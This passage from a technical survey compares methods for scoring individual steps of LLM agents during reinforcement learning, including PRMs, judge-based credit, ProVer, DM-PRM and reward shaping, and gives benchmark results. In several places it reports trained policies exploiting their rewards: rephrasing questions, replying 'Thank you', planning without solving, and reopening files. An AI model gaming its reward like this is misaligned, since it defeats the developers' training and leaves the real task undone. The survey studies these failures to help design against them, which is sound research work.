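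Estimating a step's effect from continuations requires starting each one from a copy of the same state, which a working airline can't provide. Eight continuations from the middle of the flight task would book and cancel real seats, and a customer can't answer the same question eight times as if hearing it for the first time. Even a website that the agent only reads may change its prices between continuations, and the estimate would then combine the effect of the step with that of the price change. For live environments, developers therefore need either a faithful simulator or a method that learns from attempts run once from start to finish.

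### Learning values from complete attempts

Choudhury (2025), in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, takes the second approach. The method, AgentPRM, repeats three stages:

1. **Collect attempts.** The current policy attempts each task many times. For each action *a* in a state *s*, software finds all the attempts that include this pair and averages the discounted reward that followed. If five attempts include the pair and three of them succeed, the target is 0.6 before discounting.
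2. **Train the PRM.** The PRM learns to predict these targets from the state and the action.
3. **Update the policy.** Reinforcement learning makes actions with high PRM scores more likely, with a penalty for moving far from the policy that made the attempts.

GiGPO also compares attempts that pass through the same state, but it uses the averages directly and trains no PRM. In AgentPRM, the state is the whole history of observations and actions, so two attempts share states only until they first differ. Later in a task, many state-action pairs occur only once, so the training target for each is the result of a single attempt. The PRM has to learn from many such noisy targets.

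Over three rounds, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's success rate on unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks rose from 64.9% to 73.9%, 85.8% and 88.1%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 76.1% with the same prompt. Letting the PRM choose among 16 proposed actions at each turn raised the trained model's score to 91.0%. This selection works in a live environment because the agent carries out only the chosen action. Choudhury did not train a policy on final results alone, so these figures don't show how much the step scores added.

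The quality of a process reward model (PRM) limits how long a policy can safely train on it. With a PRM trained on 10,000 attempts, the policy's success rate fell from 82% to 70% late in training while its PRM score kept rising. Choudhury tried to detect this by training several PRMs on different parts of the data, but all their scores rose together. In another run with 10,000 attempts, success fell from 64% to 32% before recovering. Adding a reference policy's estimated advantages, which came from far more attempts, kept training stable and brought success to 82%.

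The choice of training states also mattered. With the same PRM and starting policy, the first round reached 82% instead of 73.9% when half of the states came from an expert's attempts.

### Learning from demonstrations

Choudhury's second method, InversePRM, needs no final results. It starts from demonstrations by an expert and uses the fact that the reward for a single step equals a difference between two values:

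*r*(*s*, *a*) = *Q*(*s*, *a*) − γ*Q*(*s*′, *a*′),

where *Q* is the expected future reward, *s*′ is the next state and *a*′ is the action that the current policy would take there. InversePRM trains *Q* to make this difference large for the expert's steps and small for steps from the agent's own attempts. The policy then learns to take actions with a high *Q*.

With 10,000 demonstrations from an expert that solves 91.0% of the tasks, an agent trained with InversePRM solved 82.8% after one round and 86.6% after two. An agent trained to imitate the same demonstrations solved 63.4%. Choudhury explains that an imitator struggles to recover once it leaves the expert's path, while InversePRM also trains the agent in states it reaches by itself. However, InversePRM treats all the agent's own steps as negative examples, including good ones, so a valid route that the expert never took could get a low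 score.

### Separating promise from progress

Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *AgentPRM*, gave the same name to a different method. They argue that an agent's step needs two measures:

- **Promise** is the probability of success after the step.
- **Progress** is the change in promise since the previous step.

A step with a promise of 0.7 is good progress if the previous step had 0.4 and a setback if it had 0.9. For example, an agent may have to log in before it can post a comment on a website. Going to the login page makes success more likely, even though the agent leaves the page it needs.

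The PRM outputs only the promise, and its training loss penalizes errors in both measures:

loss = error in promise + β × error in progress.

The second term matters because the PRM's predictions are imperfect. Progress is the difference between two promises, so a PRM that predicted every promise perfectly would also get progress right. Scoring every step 0.1 too high causes no error in progress, but scoring one step too high and the next too low causes a large one. Xi and colleagues found that removing the second term lowered performance in their tests.

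To reduce sampling, the method estimates promise by temporal-difference learning. The target for the final step is the result of the task, and the target for each earlier step mixes that result with the PRM's own predictions for the steps after it. With the paper's setting of λ = 0.95 and no discounting for delay, the target for a step ten places before the end is about 60% the final result (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60) and 40% the PRM's predictions.

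This needs only complete attempts, so eight attempts at a ten-step task take 80 steps, compared with 360 for eight continuations after every step. In practice the difference was smaller because the tasks were short or ended early. Monte Carlo labeling used 1.9 times as many tokens on WebShop and 2.8 times as many on BabyAI, a set of grid-world tasks. PRMs trained on labels from complete attempts alone also chose better among 64 attempts, scoring 74.0% on WebShop and 94.4 on BabyAI, compared with 72.0% and 93.1 for PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels.

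However, a step counted as good in the Monte Carlo labels if any of 16 continuations succeeded, so a single lucky recovery could hide a bad step. Labels based on the fraction of successful continuations would have made a stronger comparison.

Xi and colleagues got their largest gains from beam search, which keeps several partial attempts and repeatedly extends the most promising ones. With their PRM, a 3-billion-parameter model reached 76.0% on WebShop when the search kept eight attempts and tried eight actions from each. The same search reached 54.5% with a PRM that scored promise alone and 57.0% with an outcome reward model. Each score comes from 100 tasks. Beam search needs several copies of the environment while the agent works. Choudhury considers it impractical for agents because they can't know in advance what their actions will do.

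### Dividing the credit for a result

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, avoid estimating values. Their method, iStar, trains a second language model to find successful attempts more likely, and failed ones less likely, than the policy does. The reward for a step is

β × log(probability of the action under the second model / probability under the policy).

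With β = 0.05, an action scores about +0.035 if it is twice as likely under the second model and about −0.035 if it is half as likely. The second model trains on the same attempts as the policy, so it needs no step labels or extra attempts.

The training objective compares only the total rewards of two attempts, so the second model has to use patterns across many attempts to infer which steps deserve credit. The "action" includes the agent's written reasoning, so the model can also reward phrases that tend to appear in successful attempts.

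Adding iStar to RLOO, an algorithm similar to GRPO, raised the success rate on WebShop from 77.4% to 86.5% and on a visual version of Sokoban from 86.3% to 91.7%, averaged over three seeds. GiGPO scored 84.1% on WebShop and 85.9% on Sokoban. In a single-seed test on WebShop, rewarding whole steps gave 89.1% success, compared with 82.0% for rewarding individual tokens.

Liu and colleagues also report results on SOTOPIA, a benchmark of social conversations that GPT-4o grades from 0 to 10. Scores rose from 7.92 to 8.06 and from 6.68 to 7.16, which is about 2% and 7%. Liu and colleagues mistakenly describe these as gains of up to 14% and 48%.

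### Testing only the decisive steps

If restoring states is possible but expensive, a developer can save the continuations for the steps that seem to matter most. Jung, Ramesh and colleagues (2026), in *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, do this with a method called ProVer:

1. **Propose.** When one, two or three of eight attempts succeed, a language model compares the shortest successful attempt with the failures. It can search the failed attempts and read parts of them in full. It then names a segment of one to four turns that may explain the success.
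2. **Verify.** The software restores the states just before and just after the segment, and the policy makes eight continuations from each.
3. **Credit.** If the success rate is higher after the segment, the difference is added to the ordinary GRPO advantage of the segment's tokens. Otherwise nothing changes.

If the judge picks the fourth turn of a ten-step attempt, the continuations take 8 × (7 + 6) = 104 steps instead of 360. The turn's credit still comes from the results of those continuations in the environment, not from the judge.

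Jung and colleagues trained two Qwen3.5 models on ALFWorld, WebShop and a set of search questions. These are the average scores, in percent:

| Method | Source of step credit | 2 billion parameters | 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | None | 54.1 | 60.1 |
| GRPO with as many attempts as ProVer | None | 53.6 | 59.8 |
| GiGPO | Repeated states | 55.5 | 59.9 |
| SPO-chain | Continuations at fixed points | 50.5 | 60.6 |
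| CriticSearch | A judge's verdict on each action | 54.3 | 62.3 |
| ProVer | A judge's proposal, tested by continuations | 59.4 | 64.4 |

The second row shows that extra attempts alone don't explain the gain. CriticSearch is the most informative comparison because both methods used the same language model as judge. Testing the judge's proposal worked better than trusting its verdicts in five of the six settings. The scores are averages over three evaluation runs, so they don't show how much results would vary between training runs.

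The judge's choice of segments still mattered. The 4-billion-parameter model scored 47.0% on the search questions when the usual judge, GPT-5.4-mini, picked the segments, and 42.8% when the team picked them at random and tested them in the same way. Of the judge's segments, 62.5% raised the measured success rate, compared with 19.5% of the random ones. The larger GPT-5.4 was no better as a judge than GPT-5.4-mini, and a local 9-billion-parameter judge did well on two of the three tasks.

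With ProVer, the larger policy generated 2% to 17% more tokens, depending on the task. Training time could increase by a larger percentage. On the search questions, for example, each update took 2.25 minutes instead of 1.39.

ProVer estimates credit from eight continuations, so its estimates are as noisy as any others of this kind, and keeping only the positive results biases them upward. Suppose the agent succeeds half the time with or without a segment. The measured difference in success rate will still be positive about 40% of the time, and the segment will earn a bonus of about 0.10 on average. Jung and colleagues acknowledge this bias.

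ProVer never penalizes a step, and it adds no training signal when every attempt in a group fails. CRR, the replay method for software repair, uses no judge and can assign negative credit to harmful actions.

### Asking a model about each step

In *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models*, Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) present DM-PRM, a method that scores steps without continuations or training a PRM. It uses Jev 1.13, a commercial model that answers yes-or-no questions with probabilities, and the question for each step is "did THIS step make progress toward completing the task?"

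Jev sees the task, the actions, shortened observations and a final line that says whether the attempt succeeded, but not the agent's reasoning. If *p* is the probability it gives for a step, the step's credit is

*c* = (*p* − average *p* in the group) / standard deviation of *p* in the group,

with a minimum of 0.1 for the standard deviation. DM-PRM multiplies this by a weight and adds it to the ordinary advantage.

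These are the success rates of Qwen2.5-1.5B after training, in percent:

| Method | ALFWorld, familiar rooms | ALFWorld, new rooms | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 66.3 | 63.7 | 59.1 |
| GiGPO | 86.3 | 86.6 | 66.1 |
| GRPO with DM-PRM | 90.0 | 92.9 | 72.2 |

The ALFWorld figures average three training runs. Most of the WebShop test goals also appeared in training, as they do in the benchmark's standard software. On goals kept out of training, DM-PRM's lead over GRPO shrank from 13.1 to 7.8 points, based on one run of each method.

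DM-PRM helps most when the final result is uninformative. In the first round of ALFWorld training, all eight attempts failed on 9 of 16 tasks. The agent went somewhere new, opened something or handled an object in only 21% of the steps in those attempts, but these steps made up 93% of the tenth that received the most credit. Scoring a whole ALFWorld training run cost less than $20 and took under 2% of the training time.

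### How much does the environment decide?

The methods differ in how directly the environment determines a step's score. This table runs from the most direct to the least:

| Method | What sets the score | What the scorer or judge sees | Restored states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations from every step | Measured success before and after the step | No scorer | At every step |
| ProVer | The same measurement, for one segment | A successful attempt and excerpts from failures | At two points |
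| Choudhury's AgentPRM | A prediction of average results | The history and the action | None |
| The AgentPRM of Xi and colleagues | A prediction trained partly on its own predictions | The history and the action | None |
| iStar | A model's division of the final result among the steps | The history, the reasoning and the action | None |
| DM-PRM | A model's opinion of the step | Actions, observations and the final result | None |

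InversePRM doesn't fit this order, because it learns from demonstrations and never uses the task's result. The last column covers only training, so it doesn't count, for example, the copies of the environment that beam search needs.

The methods lower in the table are easier to use on live systems, but their scoring mistakes are less likely to be caught. For example, ProVer can use continuations to reject a bad proposal from its judge, while DM-PRM has no way to test an individual score.

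### Can step credit simply be asked for?

Fan and colleagues conclude that step credit need not be learned, because a judge can be asked for it. Results from other judges are a reason for caution. Even the best judge on AgentProcessBench often missed the first error, and strong judges gave too many positive labels.

DM-PRM has some protection against these errors. As in PRO-CUA, comparing scores within a group offsets general leniency. The scorer is also given the final result, and the ordinary advantage still rewards success. The judgments are fairly easy in ALFWorld, because the game returns "Nothing happens" after a useless action. Before any training, Jev's scores averaged 0.92 for picking up an object that the task named and 0.07 for picking up another object.

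Subtracting an average doesn't help when one kind of action tends to score higher than another. On WebShop, the untrained agent usually bought the wrong product, so purchases scored 0.08 on average and searches scored 0.46. In a pilot run, purchases fell from 39 to 23 per 128 attempts within three updates. The scores may have been accurate for those purchases, but the credit still trained the agent to avoid an action that every successful attempt requires. Fan and colleagues fixed this by comparing purchases only with purchases and searches only with searches. They also reduced the weight of the credit from 1 to 0.3.

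The question also had to be adapted to each environment. In the ALFWorld version, searching a new place counts as progress, but returning to an old one without a reason does not. For WebShop, the team chose among four wordings by testing them on scripted attempts in which it knew the right and wrong steps. It also added notes to the log pointing out clicks that had no effect. DM-PRM needs no labeled training data, but it does rely on people who understand the environment.

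A control experiment shows that this understanding is hard to reduce to a simple rule. The rule it tested gave full marks to any valid action that had an effect and didn't repeat an earlier step. The agent responded by looking around and checking its inventory. After 60 updates it solved 11.4% of tasks in familiar rooms, compared with 37.1% for plain GRPO and 72.1% for DM-PRM.

In the flight example, Jev could identify the wrongful cancellation if the log included the purchase date and the refund policy. But DM-PRM cuts each ALFWorld observation at 400 characters, and a booking record cut at that length might not include the date. The scorer also needs the outcome of the attempt, which isn't available to SWE-PRM (2025) because it corrects software agents during a run.

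So far, the evidence supports asking for step credit only with one small policy, in two simulated environments where the log shows most of what matters. Fan and colleagues also ran Jev on samples from four benchmarks for locating errors, including ProcessBench, but they report only its cost and speed, not its accuracy. ProVer suggests a more direct test. Where states can be restored, researchers could run continuations before and after a sample of the steps that Jev rates highly and check whether the agent's chance of success rises.

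## How should step rewards be combined with the final reward?

An agent can take many reasonable steps and still fail, so step scores can't replace the final result. A developer who has both needs a rule for combining them. The simplest is a weighted sum:

total reward = final reward + *w* × sum of the step rewards.

### How a weighted sum fails

Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1.0 for finishing a task, and a developer adds 0.2 each time it opens a file, to encourage it to read before editing. An agent that opens the same file ten times and never finishes gets 2.0, while one that finishes without opening any files gets 1.0. If a group of four attempts has three that only open files and one that finishes, GRPO gives the attempt that finished an advantage of −1.73 and the others +0.58 each.

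A smaller bonus doesn't solve the problem. At 0.05 per opening, finishing earns more than opening the file ten times, but the agent still earns the most by reopening the file until its turns have almost run out and then finishing.

Klassen's lecture *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) describes a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm, who rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding toward a goal but did not penalize it for riding away. The cyclist rode in circles around its starting point.

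*What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) describes training a small search agent with a reward that added up the accuracy of the answer, its overlap with the retrieved passages, and penalties for extra, repeated or malformed tool calls. Between training steps 500 and 1,000, the reward rose to about 0.50 while exact-match accuracy on held-out questions fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. Training later collapsed, and doubling the maximum response length didn't prevent it. Verma blames adding the terms together, which rewards good behavior even when the answer is wrong. This is one practitioner's experience on a small budget, but it matches the arithmetic above.

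### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of step reward that cannot change which policy is best. The developer assigns each state *s* a number Φ(*s*), its potential, such as a rough estimate of how close the state is to the goal. Moving from *s* to *s*′ then earns

extra reward = γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*),

where γ is the discount factor.

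Take γ = 1, and let the potential be 0.2 while the file is open and 0 while it is closed. Opening the file earns +0.2 and closing it earns −0.2, so reopening it ten times earns nothing overall. The same cancellation happens around any loop. Over a whole attempt that visits states *s*₀ to *s*_T, the extra rewards add up to

[Φ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀)] + [Φ(*s*₂) − Φ(*s*₁)] + … + [Φ(*s*_T) − Φ(*s*_T₋₁)] = Φ(*s*_T) − Φ(*s*₀).

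If the potential is 0 at the end of every attempt, the extra rewards add up to −Φ(*s*₀). All attempts at a task start from the same state, so their total rewards change by the same amount and the best policy stays the best. Ng and colleagues also proved this for γ below 1, and showed that no other form of extra reward guarantees it without further assumptions about the environment.

The guarantee has three conditions that matter for agents:

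- **The potential depends only on the state.** A score for matching a reference call depends on the action, and so does a judge's verdict on a step. *HarnessMDP* (2026), which trains a controller for the software around an agent, includes a proof that rewarding patterns of actions can change the best policy.
- **Every attempt ends with the same potential, including failures and timeouts.** The reward for changes in the number of tests passed breaks this condition, because an attempt that stops at six of ten tests keeps its credit. Taking the credit back at the end would restore the guarantee, but a near miss would then total the same as a complete failure.
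- **Training credits each action with all the rewards that follow.** Verifiable Process Rewards credits only the immediate one. If it added up its Sokoban rewards instead, a player stepping back and forth would earn +1 on every second move.

Shaping that meets all three conditions has a limited effect on GRPO-style training. If GRPO uses one total per attempt, subtracting the group's mean removes the shaping. If it credits each step with the rewards from that step on, the shaping subtracts Φ(*s*) at each state, which can reduce noise but doesn't change what the policy learns on average. Wiewiora (2011) proved a related result for algorithms that learn the value of each action, showing that shaping has the same effect on their updates as changing the initial value estimates.

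A good potential can still give such algorithms a large head start. In a test on a simulated humanoid robot, however, *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found that shaping barely sped up learning, although it made training less sensitive to the scale of the rewards. The *HarnessMDP* experiments used no shaping and rewarded only the final result.

### Rewarding a change in the chance of success

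Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, rewarded each step of a mathematical solution for how much it changed the chance of success. They pointed out that the policy's own chance of success adds nothing here, because reinforcement learning on final results already favors actions that improve it. They therefore measured progress with a second policy, the prover:

credit for a step = *Q* + α × (prover's chance of success after the step − its chance before),

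where *Q* is the policy's own chance of success after the step and α is a weight.

The prover must be neither too weak nor too strong. Suppose the policy succeeds 30% of the time after a good step and 10% after a bad one. A prover that gives the policy four attempts and needs only one success will succeed 76% of the time after the good step and 34% after the bad one, which widens the gap from 20 points to 42. With 32 attempts, it succeeds almost every time after the good step and 97% of the time after the bad one, so the gap nearly disappears. In search experiments with a small Gemma model, the prover with four attempts worked best.

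Reinforcement learning with this reward raised accuracy by more than 7% over using an outcome reward model alone, and it needed about a sixth as many samples. A 2-billion-parameter prover worked best, even when the policy had 9 billion parameters.

It is essential to reward the change a step makes rather than the level it reaches. When Setlur and colleagues rewarded each step by a strong prover's chance of success, the policy learned only to rephrase the question. Each rephrasing left that chance high, so it was rewarded again, as reopening the file would be. Rewarding the change in that chance would have given each rephrasing a reward of about zero.

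The prover's chance of success resembles a potential, and its changes over an attempt add up to the final result minus the initial chance. Crediting each step with all later changes would therefore only rescale the final reward and subtract a baseline. Setlur and colleagues instead credit each step with only its own change. This gives up the guarantee, but a good step in a failed attempt can then earn credit.

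### Counting only the worst step

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, replace the sum of future step scores with their minimum. Their method, PURE, gives every step up to the worst one the worst step's score, and gives the steps after it 0. Here are the two rules on an invented four-step solution:

| Step | PRM score | Credit from the sum | Credit from the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
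| 1 | 0.9 | 1.6 | −0.7 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.7 | −0.7 |
| 3 | −0.7 | −0.1 | −0.7 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |

Under the minimum, ten file openings at 0.2 are worth no more than one.

In a direct comparison on mathematics, using the minimum of the step rewards worked much better than using their sum. With the sum, training collapsed at training step 25, and by training step 80 the model averaged about 30% on five benchmarks, below its score of 39.5% before training. One cause was that the process reward model gave high scores to reasoning steps that planned a solution, so the model learned to plan without solving anything. With the minimum, training stayed stable for at least 200 training steps and the model reached 49.3%, compared with 48.3% when trained on final answers alone.

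Adding final-answer checks for a tenth of the problems raised the average to 53.3%, but nearly all of that lead came from one competition benchmark. On the other four benchmarks, the three versions each averaged between 45% and 46%.

Using the minimum step reward delays exploitation of the process reward model (PRM) but doesn't prevent it. In the runs without final-answer checks, the policy eventually learned to reply "Thank you" or write nothing at all. The PRM scored these responses highly because it could not detect that no solution would follow. In one run, this began at training step 270.

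The rule also suits mathematics better than tool use. In the flight example, the two useful lookups would get the same penalty as the wrongful cancellation. An agent that repaired a mistake would get no credit for the repair.

### Paying step rewards only after success

Another remedy is to multiply the step reward by the final result. *StructReward* (2026) does this for models that reason about images and text:

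reward = 0.10 × format + 0.25 × correct + 0.75 × correct × steps × (1 + 0.15 × consistency),

where "correct" is 1 or 0, "steps" measures how well the steps match a reference, and "consistency" measures whether the last step agrees with the answer. A wrong answer earns at most 0.10, however good its steps look. A survey, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), lists a similar rule for code, Posterior-GRPO, in which the program's execution decides whether its reasoning earns a reward.

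Verma repaired the search agent with a gradual version:

reward = F1 + F1 × σ(F1) × behavior score,

where F1 measures the overlap between the agent's answer and the reference, and σ is the logistic function. The behavior score has a weight of 0 for a wrong answer, 0.31 for one that is half right and 0.73 for a perfect one. In Verma's ablations, the ungated sum kept training but did worse, and a gate with a constant weight did worst of the alternatives. Rewarding F1 alone led to collapse and excessive tool calls, so the behavior score did seem to help.

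Even with the gate, an agent can inflate its reward in successful attempts by repeating steps. An agent that reopens the file ten times and then finishes earns 3.0, compared with 1.0 for finishing directly. Averaging the step scores, or rewarding each file only once, would limit this. Verma also warns that when almost every attempt fails, the gate withholds the step rewards, so the agent learns nothing from them.

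*VeriGate* reverses the gate. It uses the final answers whenever some attempts succeed and others fail, and turns to the PRM only when all of them fail. Its ablations with a 1.5-billion-parameter model separate the effect of the gate from the way the PRM's scores become credit. These are averages over six mathematics benchmarks:

| Training signal | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Final answers only (GRPO) | 24.8 |
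| One PRM score per solution, without final answers | 10.0 |
| One PRM score per solution, only when all attempts fail | 26.7 |
| PRM credit for each step, without final answers | 21.7 |
| PRM credit for each step, only when all attempts fail | 27.8 |

The gate added 16.7 points to the first kind of PRM reward and 6.1 to the second. With the gate in place, step-level credit added only 1.1 points, so giving priority to final answers mattered more than assigning finer credit. The full method beat GRPO by 3.0 points, but about two-thirds of that lead came from one small benchmark, and the lead fell to 1.6 points with a 7-billion-parameter model.

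*Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares step scores only among attempts with the same final result. A failed attempt can earn credit for scoring better than other failed attempts, but failed attempts as a group get no bonus for convincing steps. This method outperformed outcome-only training across five mathematics benchmarks.

### Normalizing the two rewards separately

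A developer can also turn each reward into an advantage before adding them. For GRPO, Cheng and colleagues use

advantage = (final reward − mean) / standard deviation + (step credit − mean) / standard deviation,

with separate means and standard deviations for the two terms. This stops whichever reward has the larger range from dominating.

In the file example, applying the rule to whole attempts gives the attempt that finished +1.73 for its result and −1.73 for its step score. Each of the others gets −0.58 for its result and +0.58 for its step score. The two terms cancel, so the policy learns nothing from the group. If the step term has half the weight, the attempt that finished gets a total of +0.87 and the others get −0.29 each. Reopening the file a hundred times instead of ten would not change these numbers, so normalization limits the harm from extra reopening. But if every attempt fails,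 the result term is zero and the policy learns to reopen files.

The choice of average matters too. When Cheng and colleagues subtracted the average reward per step, solutions with more steps lost more, so the policy learned to write everything as one very long step. They did not test whether normalizing the terms separately works better than normalizing their sum. Verma tried four versions of GDPO, which treats each part of the reward as a separate channel, and all of them failed. Verma attributes this to the channels not being independent in that task.

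### Credit over several timescales

Huo, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Environmental Feedback*, use step scores to adjust how much of the final reward each action receives. Their method, EFCA, combines three timescales:

- **Long term:** the discounted reward *R* that follows the action.
- **Short term:** the environment's immediate reply. In ALFWorld, "You open…" counts as +1 and "Nothing happens" as −1.
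- **Medium term:** the last few replies. The score is −1 if all of them were negative, a smaller penalty if none was positive, and 0 otherwise.

With the best settings in their tests, the adjusted reward is

*R* × [1 + 0.4 × (1.5 × short-term score + 0.8 × medium-term score)],

with limits on the multiplier. A useful action gets 1.6 times its original reward, and another useless action after a run of failures gets 0.08 times, if the limits allow. Because the scores multiply *R*, they have no effect when no reward follows. In that respect, EFCA works like a success gate.

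On ALFWorld, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 95.3% with both signals and 92.0% with neither (no reweighting). It scored 91.0% with only the short-term signal and 91.4% with only the medium-term signal, both slightly worse than with neither, which suggests that the gain depends on combining the signals or on careful tuning. Raising the medium-term weight from 0.8 to 1.6 cut the score to 89.9%. On WebShop, a competing method, GraphGPO, completed more purchases correctly (78.7%, against 75.9% for this method).

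The average multiplier rose to between 1.4 and 1.5 during training. Huo and colleagues interpret this as a sign of more effective actions, but the multiplier would also rise if the policy had learned to trigger positive messages. For example, a policy that opened and closed a drawer on the way to success would earn extra credit, and the medium-term signal would not penalize it.

### Using step scores only to allocate rollouts

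The step score can also stay out of the reward. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Informed Tree Rollout for Effective Multi-Turn RL*, use it only to decide which unfinished attempts deserve more computing time. Their method, PATR, works as follows on software tasks:

1. The policy starts four attempts at a task.
2. After every 13 turns, a PRM or an LLM judge scores each unfinished attempt.
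3. The most promising attempts each split into two continuations.
4. An attempt stops if its score is more than 0.5 below the median or if it repeats an action six times. The others continue.
5. GRPO trains on all the attempts, using only their final results.

Reopening the file now brings no reward, and the repetition rule ends the attempt. On SWE-bench Verified, a 4-billion-parameter model solved 22.2% of problems after ordinary GRPO, 24.8% when the software chose at random which attempts to split, and 27.2% when a process reward model (PRM) chose them. Random splitting therefore accounted for about half of the 5-point improvement.

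The PRM's part of the gain is 12 problems out of 500, and it depends on the settings. Three of five other combinations of branching and scoring intervals scored below the random version. Li and colleagues did not test the same PRM scores as rewards, so the results don't show that the scores are better used to allocate rollouts.

The scores still influence the objective indirectly, because a stopped attempt counts as a failure even if it would have succeeded. Even so, keeping these attempts in the training group raised the PRM version's result from 25.8% to 27.2%.

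### When the step score and the final result disagree

The rules handle such cases differently:

| Rule | High step scores, failed attempt | Low step scores, successful attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Can beat a success | Can lose to a failure |
| Potential-based shaping | The final result decides | The final result decides |
| Change in a prover's chance of success | Good steps can earn credit | Harmful steps lose credit |
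| Minimum, with step scores only | Can beat a success | The worst step sets the credit |
| Success gate | Step scores earn nothing | Earns less than a clean success |
| *VeriGate* | Step scores count only if every attempt fails | Step scores don't count |
| Separate normalization | The terms partly cancel | The terms partly cancel |
| EFCA | Zero reward stays zero | Weak steps get less of the reward |
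| PATR | More continuations, but still a failure | May stop early and count as a failure |

A success gate is a sensible default when the final check is reliable and the policy succeeds fairly often, provided that repeating steps can't keep adding reward. When nearly every attempt fails, the developer needs a rule that gives credit to steps in failed attempts, but any such rule will also reward some steps that the scorer wrongly rates highly. *VeriGate* limits this risk by using such a rule only when every attempt in a group fails, but this happens on the hardest tasks, where its PRM's scores were least reliable.

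## Do step rewards help beyond a reliable final check?

If a program can reliably check whether a task succeeded, a developer can train on that check alone. This is simpler than scoring steps, and it leaves the policy fewer scores to exploit. Developers have trained several well-known models this way, so step rewards should improve results enough to justify the added complexity and risk of exploitation.

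### The case for using final results alone

The best-known example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from January 2025. Its developers rewarded correct final answers and reported that process reward models (PRMs) brought no significant gains on complex reasoning. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Is PRM Necessary?*, summarize the drawbacks that DeepSeek's report highlighted:

- It is unclear where one reasoning step ends and the next begins.
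- Step labels are too expensive.
- The policy can learn to exploit the PRM.

The first two problems are smaller for agents because a tool call marks a natural boundary between steps, and logs, tests and database comparisons can supply labels without annotators. There is still a risk that agents will exploit the rewards. But DeepSeek's verdict was about learned models that score written reasoning, so it is weak evidence about rewards computed from an environment.

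Feng and colleagues also argue that training on final answers already teaches a model to judge steps. On ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first error in a written solution, DeepSeek-R1 scored 83.5 and QwQ-32B scored 83.7. The best dedicated PRM in the comparison, with 72 billion parameters, scored 78.3. These models differ in much more than their rewards, so a second experiment is better evidence. Feng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter base model on final answers only and tested it during training. Its ability to find errors improved along with its accuracy, and on the easier problem sets, error-finding improved faster than accuracy at first.

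Models judged solutions better when they could solve the problem themselves. DeepSeek-R1 judged 82% of solutions correctly when it could solve the problem and 69% when it could not. But harder problems are more difficult both to solve and to judge, so the link doesn't show that one ability produces the other.

A separate PRM helped little in choosing among these strong models' answers and often did worse than a majority vote. The models did better when they scored their own solutions, but on difficult problems fewer than 10% of the solutions they accepted were correct.

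All of this evidence comes from mathematics. When Fan, Cong and their coauthors trained judges on final verdicts, the judges improved far less at finding errors in agent trajectories than in mathematics. Training an agent on final results may therefore not teach it to find its own mistakes.

### Does outcome supervision need more data?

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, learning from final results takes only a limited number of extra attempts compared with learning from step rewards, even though a final result provides just one number for a whole attempt.

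Their method works out step rewards from totals. Suppose attempts that contain steps A and B earn 0.6, while attempts that contain A and C earn 0.2. Then B must be worth 0.4 more than C. With enough attempts, a program can find the reward function whose step rewards best add up to the observed totals. An ordinary algorithm can then train on those step rewards. For any policy, the error in its estimated value is at most about

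*H*^1.5 × √(*C* × log(|*R*|/δ) / *n*).

Here *H* is the number of steps, *n* is the number of attempts, |*R*| is the number of candidate reward functions and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. *C* measures coverage as the largest ratio, across all states and actions, of how often the policy takes an action in a given state to how often that action appears there in the data.

The theorem relies on four assumptions:

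- The data cover every state and action that the new policy is likely to reach, so *C* is not too large.
- The final reward is the sum of step rewards, each of which depends only on the current state and action.
- The true reward function is among the candidates.
- The attempts are independent and come from one fixed policy.

The choice of *C* is the main advance. Suppose a task has ten steps, with two possible actions at each. The data come from a policy that picks at random, and the new policy always picks the first action. If the state records only the step number, the new policy takes the first action at each step twice as often as the random policy, so *C* is 2. Comparing whole trajectories instead gives a ratio of 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Jia and colleagues show that the smaller number is enough.

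Long tool-using tasks don't fit these assumptions well. If the state is the agent's whole history, as in Choudhury's AgentPRM, few attempts reach the same late state. In the ten-step example, *C* then grows to 1,024 as well, and for a 50-step task it exceeds 10¹⁵. If the state is only the current database, *C* may be much smaller, but success can depend on facts the database doesn't record, such as the customer's consent in the flight example.

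When success is rare, the data may contain no attempt with an action that success requires, and *C* is then infinite for any policy that takes that action. The theorem also assumes a fixed set of attempts, whereas most agent training collects new ones as the policy changes.

None of this proves that outcome supervision is worse for agents, because the usual guarantees for process supervision depend on the same *C* and are equally useless when it is very large. The theorem removes one general argument for step rewards, but it doesn't show that agents can do without them.

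Even where the assumptions hold, the number of attempts needed for a given error grows with the cube of *H*, so going from 10 steps to 50 multiplies it by 125 if everything else stays the same. GRPO also doesn't derive step rewards from totals. Jia and colleagues suggest that any gap seen in practice probably comes from such algorithms rather than from a lack of information in the final results. The gains from GiGPO and iStar fit this view, because both methods derive step credit from final results without an outside judge.

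### ThinkingBox: training on the final database

Microsoft's ThinkingBox is a strong example of training agents on outcomes alone. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) describes a test set of 507 customer-service and office-support tasks, such as changing a hotel booking or updating an insurance claim. After each conversation, programs check the database for missing, wrong or extra changes. Thirty tasks also have checks on the agent's final message. The reward is 1 if every check passes and 0 otherwise.

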